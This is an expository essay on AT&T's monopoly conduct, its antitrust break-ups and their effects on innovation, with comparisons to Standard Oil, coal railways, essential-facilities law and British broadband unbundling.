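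AT&T and MCI disagreed about what the FCC's 1971 decision covered. AT&T offered to connect private lines between two fixed points but refused to connect services that used Bell's local switches, such as a foreign exchange line, which gives a business in one city a local telephone number in another. MCI said it was entitled to both. Judge Richard Cudahy (1983), in *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.*, called the decision "hardly a model of clarity", so AT&T's first refusal had a plausible legal basis.

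AT&T's later conduct looks more like a campaign of delay. MCI had raised $110 million by June 1972 to build a national network, and that September it began negotiating with AT&T for connections. In August 1973, during the talks, AT&T decided, without telling MCI, to file its connection terms with 49 state regulators instead of the FCC. An AT&T official noted that the controversy "would spread to 49 jurisdictions", which would have made the terms much harder for a small company to contest. The FCC declared the manoeuvre unlawful in October. On 31 December a federal court ordered AT&T to provide the connections, and it did.

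An appeals court reversed that order on 15 April 1974. The next day AT&T told its local companies to disconnect MCI's customers on 24 hours' notice, although the FCC had warned that this would break the law and was about to issue its own decision. Eight days after the reversal, the FCC ordered AT&T to provide the disputed connections, and AT&T did so within ten days. Since AT&T could restore service that quickly, technical difficulty does not explain the earlier refusals.

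MCI also complained that AT&T charged it more for local wires than it charged Western Union, and that Bell's employees delayed installations and did them badly. AT&T denied the accusations and said the prices differed because the Western Union contract was old and no longer reflected its costs.

The evidence on pricing is weaker than the evidence on refusal. In February 1973, a month after MCI announced its national plans, AT&T announced lower prices on busy long-distance routes, many of which MCI intended to serve, and higher prices on quiet ones. Another tariff, Telpak, gave large customers a bulk discount. A company that used all 240 circuits in its Telpak bundle paid about 35 cents per circuit mile each month, while MCI's business plan assumed an average of $1. MCI called Telpak predatory, but AT&T had introduced it in 1961, before MCI existed, and the FCC rejected every challenge to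 it in 1977. Price cuts are also a normal part of competition, and they create a margin squeeze only if the owner charges its rivals too much for access or sells below its own cost.

By mid-1973 MCI had postponed 15 of its 34 planned routes and was dismissing almost a third of its staff. MCI sued AT&T, and in 1980 a jury found for MCI on 10 of 15 charges and awarded it $600 million, which the law automatically tripled to $1.8 billion. The appeals court upheld some of the findings against AT&T, threw out others, and ordered a new trial on damages. It is uncertain how much of MCI's trouble came from AT&T shutting it out. MCI based its claim on profits it had forecast in 1971 and 1972, while AT&T maintained that MCI's business lines could not have made money at market prices at the time.

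The government brought its own case in November 1974, accusing AT&T of shutting rivals out of long-distance service and equipment. It also accused Bell's local companies of buying from Western Electric even when other manufacturers sold better or cheaper products. Greene heard almost all of the evidence, from nearly 350 witnesses, but the two sides settled in January 1982, so he never ruled on whether AT&T had broken the law. He did write that several of the charges "may be well taken" and that the company's control of the local networks had made the conduct possible.

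### The case for a single regulated system

AT&T's defenders had serious arguments. Since the early twentieth century, the company had pursued what its president Theodore Vail called universal service, one interconnected system that anyone could reach. Many people wrote to Greene that AT&T had provided excellent and affordable telephone service, including to people with modest incomes and in thinly populated areas.

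Part of the method was to charge the same price for calls of similar length across the country, whatever they cost to carry. Suppose that 80% of calls run between big cities and cost 1 each, while the other 20% serve rural areas and cost 3. A single price of 1.4 covers everything:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

A newcomer that serves only the big cities can profitably charge 1.2 and take most of the customers. The original company is left with the rural calls and must raise their price towards 3. AT&T called this creamskimming and argued that it had been right to resist competitors as long as the FCC wanted uniform prices.

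The problem was real, but regulators could address it without excluding competitors. Greene pointed out that the FCC had never directly prohibited different prices for different routes and that by the mid-1970s it was clearly promoting competition. Regulators could also charge every long-distance company for using the local networks and use the money to keep local bills low. AT&T further weakened its own argument in 1973 by proposing a tariff that abandoned uniform prices for individual private lines as soon as MCI threatened the busy routes.

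Another defence of the Bell monopoly is that local networks were expensive to duplicate and every part of the system had to work with every other part. Joskow and Noll accept that such networks may contain natural monopolies, but argue that this doesn't justify a monopoly of the whole industry. Industry committees or public agencies can set common standards, as they do for computers and broadcasting.

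Integration can also lower prices. If one monopolist sells an input to another, each adds a markup. Suppose production costs nothing and the number of customers is 10 minus the price. A single monopolist would charge 5 and sell to five people. With two separate monopolists, the first charges 5 for the input, the second charges 7.5 for the finished product, and only two or three people buy. A merger would leave both customers and companies better off. But this benefit comes from removing a second monopoly, so it doesn't justify keeping out competing manufacturers or long-distance carriers, since competition would also shrink the markups.

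Bell Laboratories was AT&T's best argument for keeping research, manufacturing and telephone service in one company. Its researchers produced the transistor, the solar cell, the communications satellite, the Unix operating system and much of the technology behind mobile phones, and their work earned nine Nobel Prizes and four Turing Awards. In each year of the 1970s, the Bell System filed 0.5% to 1% of all patents by American inventors. AT&T attributed this record partly to the researchers' close ties with a manufacturer and with companies that ran telephone networks, and Greene found considerable merit in the claim.

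A monopolist has less reason to sell an invention that competes with its existing business. In a later article, Schnitzer and Watzinger report that Bell Laboratories developed an answering machine in 1934, but that managers kept it from the public because they feared people would make fewer calls. AT&T also took some seventy years to offer telephones in any colour but black. Finnish consumers could buy mobile phones two years before Americans could, although the FCC's slow decisions on radio frequencies may have contributed to the delay. These anecdotes suggest that counting the laboratory's discoveries overstates what the public gained from the monopoly, though they don't establish how many inventions the country missed.

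### Influence over the government

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T and asked a court to separate it from Western Electric. Western Electric and AT&T's Bell Laboratories worked on important military projects, and in February 1952 the laboratories' president, M. J. Kelly, asked the Secretary of Defense to help persuade the Justice Department to suspend the case until the Korean War ended. The Attorney General refused.

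AT&T had more success after the Eisenhower administration took office in 1953. That June the new Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, met AT&T's general counsel, T. B. Price, at a judicial conference in West Virginia. According to a memorandum by Price, Brownell wanted to find a way "to get rid of the case" and thought the company could easily give up a few practices without much harm to its business. Soon afterwards the Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, sent Brownell a letter that AT&T had drafted. It urged him to settle without separating Western Electric from AT&T, because doing so would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation".

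The January 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric, but confined AT&T to regulated communications and required it to license its patents. A judge approved the settlement after a brief hearing. Most of what is known about the negotiations comes from an investigation by the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee, which reported in 1959. Greene later summarised its findings.

This is close to the kind of evidence a claim of corporate capture needs. The Defense Department relied on AT&T's factories and laboratories, and it used its position to defend the company against another department. However, the Defense Department may have sincerely believed what the letter said, whoever wrote it. And if Price's memorandum is accurate, Brownell wanted to end the case before the letter arrived, so the letter may have helped him justify ending it more than it persuaded him to.

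The FCC's record is also mixed. It sided with AT&T in the Hush-A-Phone dispute and left the equipment ban in place for another decade. State regulators depended on AT&T for information. According to History of Computer Communications, their national association and 17 state commissions investigated the dangers of outside equipment in the early 1970s. They had to request the data from AT&T, which hoped to reverse the Carterfone decision. Their study covered 1,523 problem cases and found that outside equipment had harmed the quality of service.

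From 1968, though, the FCC repeatedly ruled against AT&T, so the FCC's conduct does not meet the definition of regulatory capture, which requires persistent service to the industry. But it did not consistently support competition either. In 1976 it ordered MCI to stop offering ordinary long-distance calls, and a court overturned the order. The agency's weakness explains much of this better than capture does, since a weak regulator can let a monopoly do as it likes without favouring it. Two former heads of the FCC bureau responsible for AT&T testified that the agency had never been able to enforce the law against the company because of the FCC's structure, its budget and its difficulty in getting information from AT&T.

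AT&T's influence had limits by the time of the second antitrust case. In 1981 the Defense Department and others in the Reagan administration pressed Baxter to settle, but he replied that he would litigate "to the eyeballs". AT&T agreed to give up its local companies in January 1982. By then the Tunney Act required public review of antitrust settlements. AT&T and the Justice Department tried to avoid the review by presenting their agreement as a modification of the 1956 settlement. Greene called that reasoning disingenuous and insisted on a review, which drew more than 600 public comments.

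## Did splitting up or restricting infrastructure owners work?

AT&T's two antitrust settlements come close to an experiment in restricting an infrastructure owner and splitting it up. The 1956 settlement left the company whole but made it share its patents, while the 1984 settlement took away its local telephone networks. After 1956, other inventors built more on AT&T's work in many industries, but not in telecommunications, where AT&T still controlled access to customers. After 1984, patenting in telecommunications rose by about a fifth. Other attempts at separation had weaker results, mostly because the owners found ways to meet the formal requirements without separating in practice.

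### Free patents without a market

The 1956 settlement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. Bell had charged other companies 1% to 6% of a product's net sales price to use them. After the settlement, anyone could use them free, except General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already exchanged patents with Bell. Bell could still charge reasonable royalties on its later patents, but it had to license them to every applicant. Although the settlement confined Bell to telecommunications, 58% of the patents had their main use in other industries. Many of those came from wartime projects and basic research.

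*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect by counting citations. A patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, even when those are free to use. The paper matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 others from the same year and technology class that had received the same number of citations by 1949, when the government sued.

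From 1949 to 1954, other companies cited the average Bell patent 0.179 times a year and the average comparison patent 0.183 times. Patents attract fewer citations as they age, and in 1955–1960 the comparison patents received 0.064 fewer a year. With the same decline, a Bell patent would have received 0.179 − 0.064 = 0.115. It actually received 0.135:

(0.135 − 0.115) ÷ 0.115 ≈ 17%

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changes both groups equally, but it assumes that they would otherwise have moved in parallel. They did so before 1955, the first full year after AT&T offered to license its patents. A surge of interest in Bell's technologies could also have produced the rise, but then the companies that already had access to the patents should have cited them more too. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, which had its own arrangement, did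 not.

Young, small companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, while everyone else increased theirs by about 6%. Bell had preferred to license its patents in exchange for the licensee's patents, and newcomers had few to offer.

Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications. A manufacturer could now copy Bell's telephone equipment without paying, but Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other companies' telephones. One witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was useless with "no market in which you can sell the product". The economists also checked whether telecommunications had run out of ideas, and found no sign that Bell's own patenting in the field was slowing. The version of the study published in 2020 also concluded that innovation rose only outside telecommunications.

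Some of the benefit in other industries may have come from the ban on Bell entering them, since an electronics start-up no longer had to worry that Bell would become a competitor. The ban also protected General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which didn't respond. But large companies in general hardly responded to the settlement, so the lack of response from these three doesn't rule out the explanation.

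The settlement seems to have had a large and lasting effect outside telecommunications. In narrow technology fields where Bell had to license at least one patent, other companies' patent applications rose by about 25% in the first five years compared with similar fields, and the gap kept growing after the Bell patents expired. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later said that the antitrust suit had allowed the independent semiconductor industry "to really get started". But the settlement failed to remedy Bell's control of the telephone equipment market.

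### What changed after the 1984 break-up?

The second settlement separated AT&T's local telephone networks, which were the bottleneck, from the businesses that depended on them. AT&T kept its long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories. Its local telephone companies became seven independent regional companies, often called the Baby Bells, on 1 January 1984. The regional companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks, and they could not manufacture equipment. The break-up therefore combined structural separation with an access obligation and a restriction on the new companies' business.

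The regional companies no longer had a reason to favour Western Electric. The Bell System bought 92% of its equipment from Western Electric in 1982, and by 1986 the share was 58%. The number of American companies making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

To find out whether innovation also increased, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patenting in 232 fields where Bell had been active with patenting in 6,144 closely related fields where it had not. They counted a field as Bell's if the company had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. Within digital transmission, for example, error detection and data-switching networks were Bell fields, while Morse code equipment and cryptography were comparison fields. Patenting in the two groups followed almost the same path from 1970 until the break-up was announced in 1982, and then diverged.

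Estimating the effect on Bell itself was harder, because Bell was a single company. The two economists built an artificial comparison company by taking a weighted average of other companies whose patenting had tracked Bell's before 1982. For total patents, the best match was 49% IBM, 40% Kodak and 11% General Electric.

| Measure, 1982–1990 | Estimated effect of the break-up |
|---|---|
| Patents by American inventors in Bell's fields | +19% (95% interval: 7% to 31%) |
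| The same, leaving out Bell's patents | +21% (8% to 34%) |
| Bell's own patents | −24% |
| Bell's patents among the most-cited tenth in their field | +37% |
| Number of technical categories with at least one new patent | +7% (1% to 13%) |

The 19% increase amounts to 1,065 extra patents a year, about ten times the decline at Bell's successors. Bell's decline is less certain than the overall increase. The government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement, and if IBM patented more as a result, the comparison exaggerates Bell's decline.

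Bell Laboratories remained productive in the 1980s, despite fears that the break-up of AT&T would ruin it. AT&T raised its research budget from about $2 billion at the break-up to $2.7 billion in 1988, and its researchers' work from 1982 to 1990 later earned four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards. The laboratories' president, Ian Ross, told *Fortune* that ideas were becoming products about 30% faster. Ross had an interest in making the company look good, but the figure fits the account of Bell as a monopolist that had been slow to replace its own products.

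Research also became more varied. New patents in Bell's fields cited Bell's earlier work about a quarter less often, and inventors filed patents in a wider range of technical categories. The patents' wording also suggested more novelty, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

### Could something else explain the increase?

A patent records that someone disclosed a new invention, but not whether the invention had commercial value or anyone could buy it. Bell never patented the answering machine that its managers suppressed in 1934, so a patent count would miss both the invention and the harm from hiding it.

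Research spending also rose, which suggests that at least part of the increase in patents reflected more invention. Among 78 companies outside the Bell System, spending on research and development by telecommunications companies rose from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983, while companies in related industries showed no similar jump. Companies may also start patenting more of what they invent, particularly when they face new competitors, but that alone would not explain the rise in research spending.

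Several other changes happened at nearly the same time. Software became patentable in 1981, and Congress created a specialised appeals court for patents in 1982. The court's rulings applied to every field, so they should have affected Bell's fields and the comparison fields alike. Software and data technology are a bigger concern because they could have boosted Bell's fields in particular. But when Watzinger and Schnitzer excluded software and data technology patents, the estimated increase fell only from 19% to 16%.

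The comparison cannot separate the effect of the break-up from the effects of other changes that affected only telecommunications. The FCC had been letting outsiders into the equipment and long-distance markets since the late 1960s, and some of the inventions of the 1980s may have been a delayed response. Patenting turned upward just after the announcement of the break-up rather than in the 1970s, which suggests that the break-up was the cause. But the upturn also began before the local companies changed hands. Inventors may well have been preparing for a market they knew was about to open, but the early upturn makes it harder to separate the break-up from everything else that happened in 1982 and 1983.

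The estimates also don't show who benefited. A 1990 report to Congress, cited by Watzinger and Schnitzer, put the American trade surplus in telecommunications equipment at $1.1 billion in 1978. Ten years later the country had a $2.6 billion deficit, as foreign manufacturers won customers that Western Electric had once supplied automatically. Telephone companies could buy from more suppliers, but some of the profit and manufacturing moved abroad.

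### The break-up of Standard Oil

A second case, the breakup of Standard Oil, makes coincidence less likely. The company dominated American oil refining partly through its pipelines and its exclusive contracts with railways, which rivals needed to move their oil. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split it into 34 parts. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that patenting in oil-related technologies then rose by 14.9% compared with similar technologies, with a 95% interval of 5.3% to 24.6%.

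The evidence here is weaker than for Bell. Early patent records often lack the owner's name, so the two economists could not identify the fields in which Standard Oil had been active. Instead, they counted a field as oil-related if any of its patents from the 1930s had "oil" in the title or the owner's name. A field that grew quickly after 1911 for any reason was more likely to contain such a patent twenty years later, which could make the break-up look more effective than it was. Car ownership was also rising rapidly, and the demand for petrol would have encouraged oil research even without the break-up.

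Two cases are a small sample. The Bell case was the only break-up American courts had imposed on a monopolist under the main anti-monopoly law in the century before the study.

### Separation on paper

Lawmakers can forbid a whole industry to combine two businesses without waiting for an antitrust case. In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, Khan (2019) argues that such rules need less supervision than rules about how an integrated company must behave. An authority that has separated two companies does not need to check every contract between them for favouritism. American authorities instead relied mainly on promises of good conduct when they approved the mergers of Comcast with NBC and Ticketmaster with Live Nation. Comcast broke some of its promises, and by 2019 the Justice Department was investigating whether Live Nation was using its concert venues to force customers onto its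 ticketing service.

The history of American coal railways shows how much the success of a restriction depends on its wording. Seven railways carried about four-fifths of the country's anthracite (hard coal), and they or their subsidiaries had mined 70–75% of what they carried. Independent mines therefore depended on competitors to get their coal to market. The commodities clause of the Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railways from carrying goods across state lines if they had produced them, owned them or had "any interest, direct or indirect" in them. Congress exempted timber and the railways' own supplies.

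The government believed this would force the railways out of mining. But in 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court read the clause narrowly to avoid deciding whether Congress could go that far. It held that a railway could carry coal from its own mines if it sold the coal before shipping it, and that owning shares in a coal company did not count as an interest in the coal. A newspaper report headed *Railroads Cannot Haul Coal to Market From Their Own Coal Mines* said the ruling "Opens a Big Hole in the Law".

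The Delaware, Lackawanna and Western Railroad used that loophole within three months. It paid its shareholders a dividend of $13.6 million and offered them shares in a new coal company, which 99% of them bought. The railroad's vice-president became the coal company's president, and its coal salesmen joined the new company too. The railroad agreed to sell the coal company all its coal at the mouth of the mine, at 65% of the New York price for the main commercial sizes. It still mined and carried the coal, but no longer owned it in transit.

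In 1915 the Supreme Court struck down the contract in *United States v. Delaware, Lackawanna & W. R. Co.* The court held that a railway could help set up a coal company but could not go on managing it, and that the buyer had to be free to compete. The court still allowed the two companies to have the same shareholders.

Enforcement was slow, partly because it was unclear whose job it was. LeDuc (1965), in *Carriers, Courts, and the Commodities Clause*, notes that the Interstate Commerce Commission left enforcement to the Justice Department, although one court thought the commission had the primary duty. The commission also refused to hear complaints under the clause from private parties, such as mine owners. The Pennsylvania Railroad announced in 1913 that it would sell its anthracite business. The Lehigh Valley Railroad fought on until 1923, seventeen years after Congress passed the law,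 when a court approved a plan to give its coal and railway businesses different shareholders.

The FCC tried a milder kind of separation in its 1980 Computer II decision. Computers were starting to process information as it travelled over telephone lines, and the FCC did not want to regulate computing the way it regulated telephone calls. It therefore distinguished basic transmission, which remained regulated, from "enhanced" services that stored or transformed a customer's data. AT&T could sell enhanced services and customers' equipment only through a separate subsidiary, which had to obtain transmission on the same terms as competitors.

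Computer II was only a partial structural separation, because AT&T owned both the network and the subsidiary that used it. Favouritism became easier to see, since the subsidiary had its own accounts and bought transmission openly. But AT&T's shareholders still gained whenever the subsidiary beat a rival, so the motive for favouritism remained. In 1986 the FCC decided that the duplicated staff and facilities cost too much and began replacing the separate-subsidiary requirement with accounting and access rules.

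The effect of Computer II on competition is hard to isolate because the break-up of AT&T followed so soon. The decision may have helped cause the break-up, since it made data services more attractive to AT&T while the 1956 settlement still kept it out of computing. Giving up the local networks freed AT&T from that restriction.

### What did the break-up cost?

Critics complained most about lost coordination. In *Why the former Bell system breakup was wrong*, the engineer A. Michael Noll accused AT&T and the Justice Department of "destroying the unity of the network". After the break-up, a customer with a faulty connection might have to work out whether the local company, the long-distance carrier or the telephone's manufacturer was to blame. Noll also thought AT&T had given up the wrong business, because Western Electric, which it kept, was losing at least $1 billion a year. AT&T's chairman,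 Charles Brown, called the break-up the "least worst" of the company's alternatives in *Questions and Answers with the Three Major Figures of Divestiture*.

But the network kept working. A paper abstract carried by PYMNTS (2026) describes the separation as taking "two short years with minimal adverse effects". That fairly describes the period between the settlement and the day the new companies opened, but the government had filed its case more than seven years before the settlement. The 1949 case had also taken seven years, and it left Bell intact. Delay is a particular problem in a fast-moving industry because a court may separate businesses along a line that technology has already blurred.

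Later mergers also partly reversed the separation. Congress replaced the settlement's restrictions with new legislation in 1996, and the regional companies began to buy one another. Southwestern Bell, renamed SBC, bought Pacific Telesis in 1997 and Ameritech in 1999. In 2005 it bought AT&T itself and took its name, and in 2006 it bought BellSouth. Bell Atlantic bought NYNEX and merged with the independent telephone company GTE to form Verizon, which acquired MCI in 2006. The seven regional companies of 1984 then had three owners, and the two largest sold both local and long-distance service.

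The break-up may still have had lasting effects. By 2006 many customers could make calls over mobile or cable networks, so a local telephone line was less of a bottleneck than it had been in 1984. AT&T had also spun off its equipment business, Western Electric's successor Lucent, with most of Bell Laboratories in 1996, and none of the merged telephone companies bought it back. But the mergers suggest that separation lasts only as long as the law prevents the parts from recombining.

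### When does separation work?

The clearest condition for success is that competitors must be ready to enter the market. Of the extra patents after 1984, 63% came from inventors and companies that had patented before, and 51% came from those already active in the same technology subclass. Most of the increase therefore came from companies that already had the skills but lacked a fair chance to sell. Watzinger and Schnitzer suggest that authorities could look for such companies in advance by checking who files patents in the dominant company's technologies without yet competing in its markets.

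This also complicates the comparison between the two settlements. By the 1970s MCI and many equipment makers were trying to enter Bell's markets, but in 1956 far fewer companies may have been capable of entering them. Splitting Bell then might have increased innovation less than it did a generation later.

Entrants need access to customers as well as technology. The free patents of 1956 helped companies that could sell to customers other than Bell, but did little for those whose only large customer was Bell. The 1984 settlement was able to change who made the purchasing decisions because the local networks were a recognisable bottleneck, and AT&T could hand them over as working businesses. If the bottleneck had been spread throughout the company, there would have been no obvious place to split it. Schnitzer and Watzinger leave open whether today's large technology companies control a comparable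 facility.

A break-up may still need a regulator afterwards. After AT&T was split up, the regional companies remained monopolies in their own territories, so someone had to make sure they connected every long-distance carrier on equal terms. Regulation had also helped before the break-up, when the FCC's certification system allowed households and offices to plug in other manufacturers' telephones. The break-up then opened the separate market for equipment that the telephone companies bought for themselves. Kramer (2022), in *A Lesson From the Landmark AT&T Breakup*, concludes that the result required both a specialised regulator and antitrust enforcers.

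## Did forcing owners to share their networks work?

A government can let a company keep its network but require it to serve competitors. This avoids the upheaval of a break-up, but someone has to set the price of access and notice when the owner gives rivals worse service. Some of the best evidence comes from British broadband, where sharing sped up the spread of the internet for a couple of years and gave many customers faster connections. Evidence from France suggests that sharing also discouraged some investment in newer networks. In American electricity, power plants became cheaper to run after many states opened their markets, but customers' prices did not fall with the costs.

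### A duty to share in American law

American companies can normally choose whom they deal with, but the U.S. Supreme Court made an early exception in *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912). It held that a group of railways had restrained trade by combining almost all of St Louis's bridges and yards. The court gave the owners a choice between letting other railways use the facilities on equal terms and having the combination dissolved. Under the resulting decree, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, an outside railway could become a joint owner or pay for use. The charges it paid had to put it "upon as nearly an equal plane as may be" with the owners. The court could therefore compare an outsider's terms with the owners' own instead of working out a fair price from nothing.

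A single owner is harder to deal with. The Otter Tail Power Company sold electricity to the public in 465 of the 510 towns in its part of Minnesota and the Dakotas, under franchises that lasted 10 to 20 years. When the franchises expired, some towns voted to run their own distribution systems. They needed to buy power wholesale and have it carried over Otter Tail's lines, a service called wheeling. Otter Tail refused to sell them power or to wheel it. It also sponsored lawsuits against the towns, which could not sell bonds to raise money while the litigation was pending. The town of Elbow Lake built its own generating plant. Hankinson gave up and renewed Otter Tail's franchise.

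In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that Otter Tail's refusals broke antitrust law. In 1935 Congress had considered requiring electricity companies to carry power for anyone who asked, but dropped the idea. The majority took this to mean that Congress wanted companies to make voluntary arrangements, which antitrust law would police as it did in other industries. Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented, thought Congress had deliberately left companies free to refuse unless the electricity regulator, the Federal Power Commission, intervened. The majority upheld an order requiring Otter Tail to sell power and carry it for others, but left disputes over the terms to the commission.

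MCI's suit against AT&T produced a general test. The Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983) required a company that wanted access to show four things:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor its use.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

Bell's local networks met all four conditions, so they were an essential facility. Duplicating them would have meant running millions of miles of cable and wire to homes and offices, and regulators would not have authorised such waste. MCI also wanted to connect its lines to Bell's intercity lines so that it could serve places it did not yet reach. The Seventh Circuit rejected that claim. It found that the intercity lines were not an essential facility, because building such lines was MCI's main business and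 MCI had not shown that duplicating Bell's was impractical.

*The Essential Facilities Doctrine* calls the test circular, because a judge must already believe that a facility is essential before applying the four conditions. The legal scholar Phillip Areeda objected more broadly that the doctrine starts by assuming all business assets are subject to sharing. The ruling on intercity lines partly answers both criticisms. Whether a rival can duplicate a facility depends on costs and technology, and in this case the evidence led the court to limit what AT&T had to share.

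The U.S. Supreme Court became much more sceptical of forced sharing in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A law firm that bought local telephone service from AT&T accused Verizon, which owned the local network in New York, of filling rivals' orders late or not at all. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the court had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and did not need to decide whether to do so, because the doctrine served no purpose where a regulator could already compel access. A 1996 law gave regulators that power over Verizon.

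Scalia also gave reasons to be cautious about forced sharing in any industry. It may discourage both the owner and its rivals from investing. It makes judges set prices and quantities, which they do badly, and the negotiations it requires could help competitors collude. He considered Otter Tail's case different because that company already sold the service it was withholding, whereas Verizon had to design new systems to rent out parts of its network.

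*Deconstructing Trinko (2024)* argues that the *Trinko* decision disparaged well-accepted antitrust principles and left the lower courts with a minimal role. The decision also relied on regulators to enforce sharing when the FCC was already cutting back the duty to share. Scalia accepted that antitrust has more to offer where no regulator does the same job. But his other objections would still apply, so a rival that lost its regulatory right to access could not count on a court to order access instead.

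### Europe's narrow rule and its exception

European law also began with a demanding test. The company Oscar Bronner, which published the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, wanted to pay a much larger publisher, Mediaprint, to deliver the paper through its national home-delivery network. In 1998 the European Court of Justice held that refusing access would be unlawful only if the service was indispensable, the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, and the refusal had no objective justification.

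Bronner could sell its newspaper through shops and the post, so home delivery was not indispensable. Bronner would also have had to show that a second delivery network would be uneconomic even for a publisher with a circulation like Mediaprint's, not just that a small newspaper could not afford one. This requirement stops an inefficiently small company from demanding access just because it is small, but a newcomer with no realistic way to grow may also fail the test.

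In February 2025 the court made an exception. Google had refused to make Android Auto, which displays a phone's apps on a car's screen, work with an app from the Italian company Enel X for finding and booking charging points. The court held that Enel X did not have to prove Android Auto indispensable, because Google had developed it for other companies' apps as well as its own. Google could still refuse if adding the app was technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security, and it could charge an appropriate fee if it had to develop new software to connect the app.

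The strict test still applies to infrastructure that a company built only for itself. Scalia drew a similar line when he distinguished Otter Tail from Verizon. Under both approaches, an owner that already serves outsiders has less freedom to refuse one than an owner that has never served any. That protects companies that depend on an open system, but it also gives owners a reason to keep new systems closed.

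### How does unbundling work?

Unbundling rules specify in advance what a whole industry must share, whereas a court case usually deals with one owner's refusal after the harm has begun. The American Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local telephone companies to let rivals connect their own networks to the companies' networks, buy the companies' services wholesale for resale, and rent separate parts of the network, such as the line to a customer's home. Rivals could also install equipment inside the telephone companies' buildings, which made it practical to use the rented lines.

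British rules offered similar choices for broadband. BT, the former state monopoly, owned the copper lines that ran from about 5,600 local exchanges to 28 million premises. An entrant could buy "bitstream" access and sell a connection that BT still managed. Or it could unbundle the line by taking control of it and connecting it to its own equipment in the exchange. Industry sources put the cost of unbundling at about £100,000 per exchange, most of which the entrant could not recover if it left.

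The price of access determines who benefits. In the earlier example of a margin squeeze, access cost the network owner 2 to provide, and 2.8 was the highest price at which an equally efficient rival could survive. If the regulator sets the access price at 2.8, the owner keeps its profit of 0.8 and customers still pay 3.8. If the regulator instead set it at the cost of 2, competition would push the final price towards 3.

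The FCC based its access prices on long-run incremental cost, which is the extra cost of providing part of a network, including a normal return on investment, over a period long enough to replace the equipment. It used the cost of an efficient modern network instead of what the owner had spent. If a line cost $900 to install years ago but would cost $600 to build now, the rent would cover only $600. This keeps customers from paying for outdated or wasteful spending, but an owner whose equipment becomes cheaper to replace may never recover its original investment.

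The American regulator, the FCC, soon retreated, removing the unbundling requirement from new broadband markets in 2003 and cutting it back for ordinary telephone lines in 2004. *Unbundling the incumbent and deployment of high-speed internet* (Bourreau, Grzybowski and Hasbi, 2019) dates the American abandonment of unbundled lines to 2005. From then on, competition in American home broadband came mainly from cable companies with their own networks. The European Union kept its requirement, so Britain and France provide evidence on what happens when unbundling continues.

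### What happened in British broadband?

*Unbundling the incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2014) uses quarterly data from the British regulator, Ofcom, on every local exchange from the end of 2005 to the end of 2009. Over that period, the share of exchanges where at least one company had unbundled lines rose from 12% to 36%. Because entrants chose the largest exchanges, those 36% served about 85% of telephone lines.

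| | End of 2005 | End of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband connections per 100 telephone lines | 36.5 | 62.6 |
| Share of connections: BT | 26% | 25% |
| Share of connections: entrants using bitstream | 41% | 15% |
| Share of connections: entrants using unbundled lines | 2% | 38% |
| Share of connections: cable | 31% | 22% |

These totals don't show that unbundling caused the growth in broadband. Entrants preferred dense, urban areas, where more people might have bought broadband anyway. Nardotto and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, the method used in the study of Bell's patents, to remove lasting differences between exchanges and the growth common to all of them. At the start of the period, having an unbundling entrant raised take-up by about 2.5 percentage points. The benefit then shrank by about 0.4 points a quarter, which would have eliminated it by the middle of 2007.

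A second method used the size of each exchange and its distance from the main network to separate the effect of entry from other local differences. It gave a gain of 1.7 points at the end of 2007 but a loss of 4.2 points two years later. The two methods give different dates for when the benefit disappeared, but both suggest that unbundling helped people get broadband sooner without increasing the number who eventually bought it. Take-up seemed to be levelling off at about two-thirds of households with or without unbundling.

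This comparison may understate what sharing as a whole achieved, because entrants could still buy bitstream access from BT at a regulated price in exchanges without unbundled lines. The results therefore measure the added benefit of unbundling over bitstream access. They don't show how many people would have bought broadband if BT had shared nothing.

The effect on quality was clearer. The economists also analysed about 920,000 speed tests that customers ran in 2009, adjusting for the time of day, the distance from the exchange and the local population. Unbundled lines were 18.6% faster than BT's own, while bitstream lines were 16.9% slower. An entrant that moved from bitstream to its own equipment therefore offered a connection about 43% faster:

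1.186 ÷ 0.831 ≈ 1.43

Customers of O2, one of the entrants, had connections 66% faster than BT's. BT's service was no faster where it faced these entrants than elsewhere, so the improvement came from the entrants' equipment and not from BT's response to them. The gain in quality remained after the gain in take-up had gone, but the speed data cover only one year, so they do not show how long it lasted. The data also lack prices, so the study could not calculate the total benefit to customers.

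The British results partly support the American reliance on competition between networks. Cable raised broadband take-up by about two percentage points throughout the period, and unbundling made less difference where cable was available. But cable reached only about half of British premises, and extending it was too expensive. The other half had a choice of fixed broadband supplier mainly through rivals' access to BT's lines.

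### Did sharing discourage investment?

Telephone companies argued that nobody would build new networks if competitors could use them at cost. Suppose a new network costs 100 and has a 50% chance of attracting no customers. To break even on average, the owner must earn 200 if the network succeeds. If the regulator lets the owner recover only 100, the owner expects to lose 50. Rivals can wait to see whether the network succeeds before renting capacity on it. A regulator can allow a higher return to reflect the owner's risk, but it has to estimate how risky the network was when the owner decided to build it.

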